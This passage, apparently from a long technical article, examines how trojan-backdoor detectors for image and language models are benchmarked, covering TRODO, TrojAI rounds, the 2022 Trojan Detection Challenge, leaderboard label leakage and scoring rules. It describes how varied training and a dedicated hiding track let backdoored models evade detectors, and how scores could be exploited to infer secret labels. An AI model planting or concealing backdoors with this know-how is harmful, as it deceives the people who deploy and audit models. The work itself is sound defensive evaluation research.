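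One way to handle unfamiliar attacks is to use a detector that doesn't learn from trojaned models. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, called TRODO. It takes images unlike those the network was trained on, such as heavily distorted photographs, and records the network's confidence in its top class for each one. It then alters each image slightly to raise that confidence. The idea is that planting a trojan leaves blind spots, where small changes can easily make the network assign a meaningless image to one of its classes with high confidence. TRODO flags the model if the average rise is larger than expected from a clean network.

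The researchers tested TRODO on eight attacks and five image datasets, with 160 trojaned and 160 clean models for each dataset and type of label change. For trojans that send every triggered image to one class, its average accuracy was 90.7% when it had a few clean images from the training distribution and 79.4% when it had none. For trojans that change each class to a different one, the averages were 87.5% and 79.2%.

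The comparison with older methods needs caution. On trojans that change each class to a different one, Neural Cleanse averages 23.1% accuracy and MNTD 23.8%. A program that called every model clean would get 50% on a set where half the models are trojaned. Scores that far below chance mean that the detectors were systematically wrong, or that something went wrong in how the researchers ran or scored them. The paper does not explain the low scores.

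TRODO did worse on TrojAI's image rounds. Mirzaei and colleagues report these accuracies:

| TrojAI round | TRODO's accuracy |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 85.7% |
| August 2020 | 78.1% |
| December 2020 | 77.2% |
| February 2021 | 82.8% |
| September 2022 | 61.3% |

The last figure is only modestly above chance. Many TrojAI teams did much better on that round, but they had labelled examples from it. TRODO also depends on which images its users choose for setting the threshold and running the test. Its accuracy on handwritten-digit networks was 94.6% with pictures of clothing and 70.9% with photographs of animals and vehicles. When the researchers trained trojans specifically to fool TRODO, its accuracy on the trojans that change each class to a different one fell from 87.5% to 75.9% in the worse of two trials.

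A detector can also rate clean models as more suspicious than trojaned ones when the attack is unfamiliar. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests the existing detector MIA on attacks that affect the whole picture instead of a single object. With one attack and one architecture, MIA's AUROC was 0.91 on models trained on one image collection and 0.40 on models trained on another. On a different attack it was 0.00, so every clean model got a higher score than every trojaned one. Reversing the scores would raise that AUROC to 1.00, but a buyer who doesn't know the attack can't know when to reverse them.

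### The same attack with different training

Detectors can fail even when the architecture, task and trigger are familiar. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied only how intensively a small language model, RoBERTa-base, learned its trojan. For "moderate" training, they poisoned 3% of the texts and stopped once the trojan worked on 70% of triggered texts. For "aggressive" training, they used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. For "conservative" training, they poisoned fewer texts, used a lower learning rate and stopped at the same 70%. Accuracy on ordinary texts differed by at most two points between the three versions.

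They tested two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a random forest that classifies statistics of each layer's weights, modelled on the winning entry of the 2022 challenge. On TrojAI's sentiment models from January 2022, PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned models, and DBS and the random forest each caught 69%. The researchers then made 18 comparisons on their own models, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the random forest went from catching 100% of the trojaned hate-speech classifiers to none.

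The inversion methods fail for different reasons after very conservative and very aggressive training. After conservative training, the search may find the trigger, but the model's response to it is too weak to look suspicious. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar ones, so nothing guides the search toward the trigger.

The random forest did poorly on aggressively trained models, even though aggressive training moves a model's weights much further from those of a clean model, which ought to make a trojan easier to detect. The random forest had been trained on 100 models that used TrojAI's usual settings, and it apparently learned features of trojaned models that are specific to those settings.

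Most of the new settings were close to those in TrojAI's January 2022 collection. According to Yan and colleagues, that collection used 197 trigger phrases but a narrow range of training settings, with 1 to 10% of the data poisoned and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. Conservative training poisoned 0.5% of the data and used half the lowest of these learning rates. Aggressive training used a learning rate of 0.00005, although its 200 passes through the data were a bigger departure.

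The conservative trojans had average success rates of 74 to 91%, so an admission rule like TrojAI's 95% minimum would exclude most of them. PICCOLO, which had the most trouble with conservative training, would look better as a result.

The study counts only how many trojaned models each detector catches at a fixed threshold. A fall from 100% to zero could mean that the detector no longer ranks trojaned models above clean ones, or only that the trojaned models' scores have all dropped below the threshold. To tell these apart, benchmark makers would also need to train clean models and compute the AUROC at each training intensity. They could then hold out the most and least intensively trained models, as they would hold out an architecture.

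### The hard-to-detect trojans of 2022

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had a separate track in which entrants planted trojans and tried to hide them. Each entry consisted of 200 trojaned networks that recognise handwritten digits. The organisers ran three detectors on it, including MNTD, and took the highest AUROC as the entry's score, so lower was better for the entrant. Ordinary trojans scored 94.1%, and the organisers' own harder version scored 73.9%. The three best entries scored 54.2%, 52.6% and 49.3%, which is about chance.

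The organisers hadn't foreseen that their scoring rule would reward entrants for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%. This was a flaw because a detector at 10% is as useful as one at 90% once its scores are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' version after allowing for this. MNTD performed at chance even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted networks.

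For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit networks and trojaned half of them using the method of NJUST, the second-placed team. The established detectors did badly, with AUROCs of 60.3% for Neural Cleanse, 49.8% for MNTD and 49.0% for ABS. Two finalists, Di Tang and IUB, scored 100%, and Exness scored 99.7%.

#### What the finalists could train on

The finalists had no labelled examples of these trojans. The announcement *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022) explains that the organisers wanted to test existing detectors and measure the effect of a shift in the data. They changed only the method of planting the trojans and kept the same architecture, task and mix of triggers and target labels, so the final round is a split by attack in a narrow sense.

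They did have labelled networks from the main competition, including 250 digit networks from the detection track. Entrants could combine data from different tracks, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*. The two tracks on analysing trojans add about 250 trojaned digit networks, and the hiding track adds 200 clean ones, bringing the total to about 700. The organisers expected finalists to reuse their detectors unchanged and allowed them five submissions over three days.

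#### Better detection or traces of training

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be caught by a new one. The scores clearly support this for these 1,000 networks, but it is less clear what the new detectors recognised. All 500 trojaned networks came from one team's training method, and the organisers don't report using it on any clean networks. A detector could therefore have told trojaned networks from clean ones by how they were trained, as with the near-perfect scores in the detection track.

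The lack of labelled examples makes this less likely, because a detector trained only on earlier networks couldn't have learned a quirk specific to NJUST's method. But it could have learned a trace that the two methods share. For example, if NJUST's method also involved extra training, a detector that had learned to recognise extra training would have worked on NJUST's networks too.

The finalists also had all 1,000 test networks on their own machines. If NJUST's method left a distinctive mark, a program could have sorted the networks into two groups without any labels. A single submission would then have revealed which group was trojaned, because the score would have been close to either 100% or zero. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the organisers checked the winners' code against the rules. But withholding labels doesn't fully prevent participants from adapting their detectors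 to a test set they can see all at once.

On balance, the final round is better evidence of real detection than the detection track, because the successful detectors had to work on trojans planted by an unfamiliar method. A stronger test would add matched clean networks, use several entries instead of one, and include larger networks, since the ones in this round only recognised handwritten digits.

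Even that test would cover only the attacks its designers thought to include. Yan and colleagues cite proofs from 2022 and 2024 that some backdoors are infeasible to detect under certain assumptions, so a detector that succeeds on any finite set of attacks may still miss some trojans.

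## Keeping the test set secret under repeated submissions

Each submission to a leaderboard can weaken even a careful split, because the score depends on the secret labels and the team learns something about them from it. A team that submits often enough can fit its detector to that test set, which Reese and colleagues compare to gradient ascent by hand.

### How a score reveals labels

A single AUROC can sometimes reveal every label in a test set. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four test items, which in trojan detection would be models. Suppose a team submits the probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and gets back an AUROC of 0.75. That score is possible only if the first and third models are trojaned and the other two are clean, so the team can now submit a perfect answer.

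Whitehill proves that the number of labellings that fit a given score grows exponentially with the size of the test set. But a team that knows how many models are trojaned can still infer some labels from a high score. With 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees that the 24 highest-ranked models are trojaned and the 24 lowest-ranked are clean, because a single misplaced model among them would lower the AUROC by more than 0.01.

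Cross-entropy, TrojAI's original main metric, leaks more because it depends on the exact probabilities. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows that carefully chosen probabilities can reveal all the labels, even if the organisers add noise to the scores. For example, suppose a team submits probabilities p for three models, with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of 1, 2 and 4. The cross-entropy is then a known constant minus a third of the summed log-odds of the trojaned models. If that sum is 5, the first and third models must be trojaned. The team can cover more models by doubling the log-odds for each one, until the reported score has too few decimal places to distinguish the possible sums.

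### The best of many guesses

A team can also profit from repeated scoring without trying to decode anything. If it submits many detectors and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects partly for luck. The table shows the AUROC that the best of several entries typically (in the median case) reaches when every entry ranks the models at random:

| Test models, half of them trojaned | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
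|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 288 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

With 12 models, there is a one in ten chance that at least one of 100 random entries ranks them perfectly. This assumes the entries are independent. A team's real submissions are often variations on one detector, so their scores vary less by chance.

The same selection happens on leaderboards for language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best one. In its simulations, the expected top score rose with the number of versions tested.

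A participant can inflate a test score more by combining random submissions than by picking the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a participant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. The resulting advantage over chance grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored items.

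On a test set of 100 models, a majority vote built from 100 random entries agrees with about 71% of the labels, and the best single entry agrees with about 62%. On new models, both would be right half the time.

Organisers usually respond by limiting submissions and rounding scores, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). Rounding has to be coarse to help, because Blum and Hardt's attack still works when the error in each score is as large as 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a test set of 100 models. Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a statistically significant margin. But the 2016 paper reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples, and test sets of neural networks are often small.

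Across 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real photo-rating contest, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the 3,600 publicly scored items. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder.

### TrojAI's sealed evaluation

TrojAI kept both the labels and the test models secret. A submission went through these steps:

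1. The team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server accepted no incoming connections and instead checked the drive for new files about every ten minutes.
2. The team could first try the container on a small debugging server. NIST's *System Architecture* gives this server a 30-minute limit and a small public dataset, so a crash there revealed nothing about the secret models.
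3. For the official test, NIST copied the container into a virtual machine without network access and ran it on the secret test set, with a limit of 36 hours.
4. NIST suppressed everything the container wrote to its log during this run, since a program could otherwise have copied details of the models into the log.
5. NIST posted the score on the leaderboard. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours, depending on how busy the server was.
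6. NIST ran the best detectors on the holdout set as well. Later, when it left old rounds open to new submissions, its evaluators decided when to run this check.

Two submissions a day add up to about 60 a month, and Reese and colleagues report that teams made tens to hundreds in a round. Some of these were small adjustments. In one round, a team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The team was mostly adjusting its stated probabilities, which may have helped on new models too, but it was using leaderboard scores to guide the adjustments.

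Even if the test models are sealed, the scores can reveal their labels. Besides the main score, NIST sent each team the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts at every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. From these, a team could work out how many trojaned and how many clean models received probabilities in each of 100 narrow bands. A container could have computed an arbitrary but repeatable number from each model's weights and returned it as the probability. With 100 test models, each band would hold one model on average. A second container could then repeat the computation and give each model the more common label in its band. It would classify about 84% of the test models correctly without any ability to find trojans.

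There is no evidence that any team tried this. The holdout set would have exposed it, because the lookup would do no better than chance on models that had never contributed to a returned score. Returning holdout scores would weaken this check, so organisers should keep them private and use the holdout set rarely.

### Hidden labels on downloadable networks

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge hid only the labels. Participants downloaded the validation and test networks and uploaded their predictions. This made the challenge much easier to run and to enter than TrojAI, where teams had to write software that ran unattended on somebody else's machine, and fixing a crash could take several rounds of uploading and waiting.

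The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge used separate validation and test phases. From 19 July to 17 October 2022, teams could submit five times a day on the 1,000 validation networks, or about 450 times in all. These scores did not count towards the final ranking. The test phase then lasted a week and allowed five submissions in total. One of the organisers announced in *Test phase has started* (mmazeika, 2022) that the test scores would stay hidden during that week and that each team's best submission would decide its rank.

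Hiding the scores was probably the most effective of these rules, because a team can't adjust its detector to scores it doesn't see. Taking the best of five submissions still rewards luck, but a guessing team would gain only about 0.02 on 1,000 networks (see the table above). Repeated attempts at the test set therefore can't explain the winners' near-perfect scores.

Organisers also need to define who a submission limit applies to. The day before the test phase, zhentingwang (2022) asked in *Max submission times for test phase* whether the limit of five applied to a team or to each member. An organiser answered that it applied to each member, which would have given large teams more attempts. Less than two hours later, the organisers changed the limit to five per team and said they would delete any extra submissions. The rules also disqualified anyone who opened several accounts to get around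 the limits.

The ban on training additional trojaned networks in the detection and analysis tracks was harder to enforce. Mazeika and colleagues explain that allowing it would have favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers relied on an honour system and checked the winners' code by hand, but code that shows how a team built its final detector may still leave out experiments that led to it.

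### Training, test and holdout scores in February 2021

TrojAI's evaluators looked for overfitting in the image-classification round of February 2021, which had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. They ran the submitted detectors on all three sets and compared their cross-entropy. A detector that had memorised its training models should do much better on those than on the other two sets. If a team had extracted information about the test set through repeated submissions, its detector should do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

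Reese and colleagues show the results for three groups of submissions. The Purdue–Rutgers team's first detector did poorly on all three sets. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, a clear sign of overfitting. The fifth did worse on the training models but improved enough on the test and holdout models to beat the round's target. SRI's last submission showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A group working with SRI made many submissions but never came close to the target.

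Training scores were often better than test scores, but test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. The evaluators concluded that the teams had somewhat overfitted to the training models but had not fitted their detectors to information extracted from the test set.

This makes large-scale leakage unlikely for the detectors shown. A small leak could have gone unnoticed, because for a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two sets of 288 models. The result also covers only one round. Reese and colleagues also report that combining several detectors improved test scores, but that the combinations performed inconsistently on holdout data.

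Comparing test and holdout scores cannot reveal a shortcut that the training, test and holdout sets all share, such as longer training for every trojaned model. A detector that relied on it would score equally well on all three. The wrong labels in TrojAI's next round, in March 2021, were also a flaw shared by all three sets. Similar test and holdout scores are evidence that a team did not tune its detector to the test set, but they are only weak evidence that the detector finds trojans.

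### Outside scrutiny and smaller training sets

Secrecy makes flaws in a test set harder for outsiders to find. Researchers can check a public training set for shortcuts, and if the makers split the collection at random, a shortcut in the test set will usually be in the training set too. But only the organisers can find an error that affects the test set alone. Publishing the test models after a round would let others check them, but the round could then no longer serve as a blind test. TrojAI later kept rounds open, so the test models had to stay secret, and outsiders could not check them, for as long as teams could submit.

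A partial solution is to test old detectors on new models. From 2022, NIST required each container to include a mode that relearns the detector's parameters from the labelled models it is given. NIST said it wanted to study how a detector's settings affect it and to move towards detectors that users need not tune by hand. Organisers could also use this mode to retrain a detector on a new collection of models and test it there, where labels memorised from the old test set are useless.

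TrojAI also reduced the number of labelled training models, in some cases to one clean and one trojaned model. The only collection that small in Reese and colleagues' dataset list comes from an October 2024 round on removing trojans. The smallest training set for detection, from the same month, had 11 language models. Small training sets are closer to the situation of a buyer who has a suspicious model and few similar ones to compare it with. They also make shortcuts harder to learn from the labels. With only two models, almost any feature separates the trojaned one from the clean one, so a team needs a theory of what a trojan looks like or a method developed on other models.

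Reese and colleagues say that most teams managed to adapt their techniques to small training sets. But in the October 2024 detection round, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6. The small training set may only partly explain this, since the round also used large language models and trojans without fixed wording.

Small training sets also give teams more reason to use the leaderboard as a source of information. In that round the test set had 136 models, over 12 times as many as the training set, so a team might have learned more from repeated scores than from the labelled examples. The dataset list shows no holdout set for that round, for the question-answering round of August 2023 or for the language-model round of April 2024. Without one, the evaluators could not repeat their comparison from February 2021.

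## Choosing the score: cross-entropy, Brier score and AUROC

A detector assigns each secret test model a probability of containing a trojan, and the organisers then turn these probabilities into a score. TrojAI's leaderboard computed cross-entropy, the Brier score and AUROC. These scores can rank two detectors in opposite orders, so the choice affects who wins and what teams work on.

### Scoring the probabilities

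Let p_i be the detector's stated probability that model i is trojaned, and let y_i be 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. For n models,

cross-entropy = −(1/n) · Σ [ y_i · ln p_i + (1 − y_i) · ln(1 − p_i) ]

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both cross-entropy and the Brier score. Answering 0.5 every time gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and a Brier score of 0.25. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the cross-entropy penalty is 2.3, and at 0.999 it is 6.9. The Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.998. The Brier penalty for a single model is never more than 1, while the cross-entropy penalty has no upper limit.

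Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a detector gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose that probability is q and the detector reports p. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The expected cross-entropy changes with p at the rate (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This rate is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected cross-entropy is also lowest when p equals q.

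The average distance between p and y is a plausible score, but it isn't proper. If q is 0.7, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so exaggerating gives a better expected score than reporting p = 0.7.

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the models it scores at 0.8 are trojaned. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If half the models in a test set are trojaned, a detector that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

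AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose a threshold or to check whether about 90% of the models scored 0.9 have trojans.

### One detector at four levels of confidence

Suppose a detector gives the right verdict on 90% of the trojaned models and 90% of the clean ones, and always states the same confidence in its verdict. Only that confidence changes between the rows:

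| Stated confidence | Cross-entropy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

At 99.9% confidence, this useful detector gets about the same cross-entropy as no detector. Clipping fixes this by lowering every probability above some limit, such as 0.9, to that limit, and raising very low probabilities to a matching lower limit. Clipping the third row's probabilities at 90% halves its cross-entropy without changing any verdicts.

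Overconfidence also makes cross-entropy noisier. On a test set of 100 models, one additional error raises it by 0.022 at 90% confidence and by 0.069 at 99.9%.

### TrojAI's target and the move to AUROC

TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main metric. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the target for the first image round as a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half that of always guessing 50%. To reach this target, a detector that assigns 89% confidence to every answer needs about 89% accuracy, one that assigns 99% needs about 93%, and one that assigns 99.9% needs about 95%.

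Five entries met the target on the test set, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. The table combines its results with the test scores that Reese and colleagues list:

| Entry | Cross-entropy, test | Cross-entropy, holdout | AUROC, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first entry | 0.328 | 0.225 ± 0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, second entry | 0.341 | 0.233 ± 0.083 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.303 | 0.281 ± 0.117 | 0.920 |
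| trojaicy | 0.346 | 0.399 ± 0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.343 | 0.414 ± 0.127 | 0.895 |

Here cross-entropy and AUROC rank the entries in the same order. But with only 100 holdout models, the 95% margins are wide. For the last three entries they include the target, so whether those entries beat it was partly luck.

NIST mislabelled two test models in this round as trojaned, which could also affect scores. Being 99% sure that both were clean would have added 0.09 to a detector's average cross-entropy, about a quarter of the target.

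Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to clip them. Cross-entropy rewards an overconfident detector for moving towards 0.5, as a proper scoring rule should. NIST's analysts objected that it encouraged answers closer to 0.5, but the amount of effort teams spent on adjustments is a better objection. The 14 submissions mentioned earlier, which one team used mostly for such adjustments, were in the September 2022 round, when cross-entropy was still the main metric.

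The programme later switched to AUROC to measure how well a detector separates trojaned from clean models without penalising it for poor calibration. The other scores had been on the leaderboard for some time. Kulp-McDowall announced the addition of the Brier score and a confidence interval for cross-entropy in October 2020, but neither the Brier score nor AUROC had mattered much before the switch.

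### The detector that answered only 0 or 0.92

In the December 2022 round on malicious PDF files, the entry with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.958. Another entry from the same team, not limited to these two probabilities, had the highest AUROC in the round, 0.992, but a higher cross-entropy of 0.244.

The published scores suggest what the first entry probably did. Suppose that half of the 120 test models were trojaned, and that the detector gave 0.92 to all 60 of them and to 5 of the 60 clean ones. Its AUROC would then be 0.958 and its cross-entropy 0.147, matching the published figures. Of the 65 models it flagged, 60 would be trojaned, or 92%, so 0.92 would be almost exactly the best probability to give them.

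Assigning probabilities of 0 was risky, because a single trojaned model given a 0 would have made the cross-entropy infinite. In a later study of combined detectors, the evaluators replaced 0 with 10⁻¹² to avoid infinities. Even under that rule, one such miss would have added 27.6 to the total and raised the average over 120 models by 0.23.

Reese and colleagues don't say whether the team chose 0.92 from its results on the training models, which would be good calibration, or found it by resubmitting, which would mean it fitted the detector to the test set.

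The entry with the higher AUROC would be more useful to a buyer who can inspect only a few models by hand and wants to start with the most suspicious, because the other entry gives all 65 flagged models the same score. But according to NIST's guide to the leaderboard, the main results table shows only each team's entry with the lowest cross-entropy. Under that rule, the entry with the highest AUROC in the round would have appeared only in the longer table of all results.

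### Other disagreements

These results come from Reese and colleagues and from Huster and colleagues, whose linear classifier competed in several rounds:

| Round | Detector | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | one team, average of 6 entries | 0.999 | 0.448 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | another team, average of 5 entries | 0.999 | 0.128 |
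| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | linear weight classification | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | linear weight classification | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | best competing entry | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| A malware round | weight statistics (International Computer Science Institute) | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The averages in the first two rows cover only entries with a cross-entropy below 0.5, because NIST's analysts filtered out the rest. The first team's other entries may have been worse.

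Huster and colleagues call cross-entropy a strictly more difficult metric than AUROC because it tests calibration as well as accuracy. A low cross-entropy does require both, but a detector with a lower cross-entropy can still rank models worse. In the question-answering round, their own entry beat the best competitor on cross-entropy but lost on AUROC.

The malware result shows how much AUROC can leave out. NIST's analysts cite a textbook that calls an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 acceptable, a range that includes this detector's 0.72. Yet its cross-entropy was worse than if it had assigned every model a probability of 50%. Reese and colleagues attribute the high cross-entropy to occasional, highly confident errors.

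### Can the buyer repair the probabilities?

The best argument for AUROC is that poor calibration is often easy to fix, while a poor ranking is not. Suppose a detector gives every trojaned model 0.99 and every clean model 0.59. The ranking is perfect, but the cross-entropy is 0.45, close to the first team's average in the table. A standard repair is to convert each probability to log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then compute

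p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

where a is positive and both a and b come from labelled models. With a = 1 and b = −2.48, the two answers become 0.89 and 0.11, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.11. The order of the models stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A benchmark that ranks detectors by raw cross-entropy could reject this detector in favour of a worse one because nobody had adjusted two numbers.

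However, the unrepaired detector is useless at a threshold of 0.5, where it flags every clean model. Another detector might give trojaned models 0.64 and clean ones 0.36. Its AUROC is also 1 and its cross-entropy is also about 0.45, but it makes no errors at the same threshold. Because the two detectors score about the same on both measures, only their verdicts at a stated threshold distinguish them.

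The repair also requires labelled models that resemble the ones the buyer will scan. Huster and colleagues tuned their classifier to minimise cross-entropy on held-out training models. The test models in the February 2023 object-detection round were unfamiliar, and all seven versions they tried had AUROCs near chance. The versions' cross-entropies ranged from 0.71 to 1.14, all worse than a constant guess of 50% would score. Tuning had not prevented overconfidence on unfamiliar models, and some versions were much more overconfident than others.

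If a detector can't recognise a new kind of trojan, it does a buyer less harm by outputting 0.5 than 0.01, because the buyer then knows to look further. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these two failures. The detectors in TrojAI's October 2024 language-model round had AUROCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0, so their probabilities were misleading as well as uninformative.

Cross-entropy has the opposite defect if organisers publish it alone, because it doesn't show how well a detector ranks models. In the study of combined detectors, a weighted sum of 12 detectors from the August 2020 image round had a cross-entropy of 0.267 on the test set and 0.716 on the holdout set. The evaluators report no AUROC for it, so readers can't tell why the cross-entropy rose. The ranking may have collapsed, or a few very confident errors may have caused most of the increase, in which case clipping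 the predicted probabilities would have brought it back down.

On balance, AUROC is the better main score for comparing research methods when every team has enough labelled models to calibrate on. It is not enough for choosing a detector to use, because a buyer has to pick one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, including many with false-positive rates that no buyer would accept. Even well-calibrated probabilities from a benchmark apply only to populations with the same share of trojaned models as the benchmark, which is usually one half.

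### Crashes and time-outs

A detector that crashes or runs out of time leaves gaps in the list of probabilities, and the organisers need a rule for filling them. Time limits can be tight. When TrojAI's image test set doubled from 144 to 288 models in October 2020, Kulp-McDowall announced that the limit would increase from 24 to 36 hours. The average time per model therefore fell from 10 minutes to 7.5, which is a problem mainly for slow methods such as trigger inversion.

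Later analyses of TrojAI did not all follow NIST's rule of entering 0.5 when a detector runs out of time. The study of model settings left missing answers out of the cross-entropy, counted any answer of exactly 0.5 as wrong, and excluded detectors that had covered half of the models or fewer. The study of combined detectors replaced non-numeric answers with 0.5. A crash could therefore be left out of the cross-entropy in the first study but count as an undecided answer in the second.

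Leaving out the failures is the worst option for a leaderboard because it favours detectors that fail on difficult models. A program could even be written to stop whenever its confidence was low.

Entering 0.5 works well for cross-entropy and the Brier score, where each failure costs the same as a guess. It works badly for AUROC. Take a test set of 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, and a detector that fails on ten of each. It ranks the other 80 perfectly, with the trojaned ones above 0.5 and the clean ones below. The three possible rules give very different results:

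| Rule for the 20 failures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.00 |
| Enter 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Count every pair that includes a failed model as half right | 0.82 |

Entering 0.5 barely lowers the AUROC here because 0.5 happens to lie between the detector's scores for trojaned and clean models, so most pairs with one failed model are still ranked correctly. If the detector's scores all lay between 0.6 and 0.9, the same rule would rank every failed model as the least suspicious. The third rule treats a failure as a coin toss, wherever the scores lie.

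Organisers also have to decide how to handle outputs that aren't probabilities. Evaluators at the Johns Hopkins laboratory tracked the share of outputs that were below 0, above 1 or not numbers. NIST's leaderboard lists errors in launching a detector and in reading its results. It makes sense to rerun a detector if the testers' server caused the failure, and to apply the published rule otherwise.

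### What to publish together

No single score covers all of this, but a short set of figures does:

- AUROC within each architecture, with a confidence interval.
- Cross-entropy and the Brier score for the probabilities as submitted, next to the values for constant guessing. The organisers should clip everyone's answers to the same published limits. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, no error can cost more than 4.6.
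- Cross-entropy after a repair like the one above, with a and b fitted only on the training models. If the score improves a lot, the detector's main problem was its scale. With a dozen training models, the fit will be too unreliable to mean much.
- The share of trojaned models caught and the share of clean models flagged, at a threshold that the team fixed before the test.
- The number of failed scans, separately for trojaned and clean models, and the running time. Failed scans shouldn't count as verdicts in the threshold results, since some buyers will reject a model they couldn't scan and others will install it.

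A histogram of the probabilities, with trojaned and clean models in different colours, is also useful. The Johns Hopkins evaluators built a dashboard that plots one for every submission. In the image round of February 2021, it showed that one team's entry had rated nearly every model as trojaned with very high confidence. An earlier entry from the same team had spread its scores much more evenly and performed far better. Once a round has closed for good, organisers can also publish the individual probabilities and labels so that others can calculate whichever score they need.

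## From a half-trojaned test set to realistic base rates

Trojans are probably much rarer among the models that a buyer or model-sharing site scans than in a half-trojaned test set. Most of a detector's alarms can therefore be false, even if its true and false positive rates are the same as they were on the test set.

### The share of alarms that are true

Let b be the base rate, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of trojaned models that it flags) and f its false-positive rate. Of all the models scanned, a share s·b are trojaned and flagged, and a share f·(1 − b) are clean and flagged. Therefore

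share of alarms that are true = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

For a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a scan of a million models gives these results:

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
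| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a trojan by s/f, which is 19 here, so even odds become 19 to 1 and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% only lifts the share of true alarms from 1.87% to 1.96%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument into computer security. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records and suffers two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is suspicious. Even if the detector misses nothing, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson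 concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

Model scanning differs from intrusion detection in that some users scan very few models. A company that vets ten models a year with a 5% false-positive rate gets a false alarm about every two years and has time to investigate each one thoroughly. At the same rate, a site that checks 2,500 new models a day gets about 125 false alarms daily. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 for both, an alarm is equally weak evidence for both, but only the site is likely to start ignoring its alarms.

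### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Three invented detectors show how much AUROC can leave open at very low false-positive rates.

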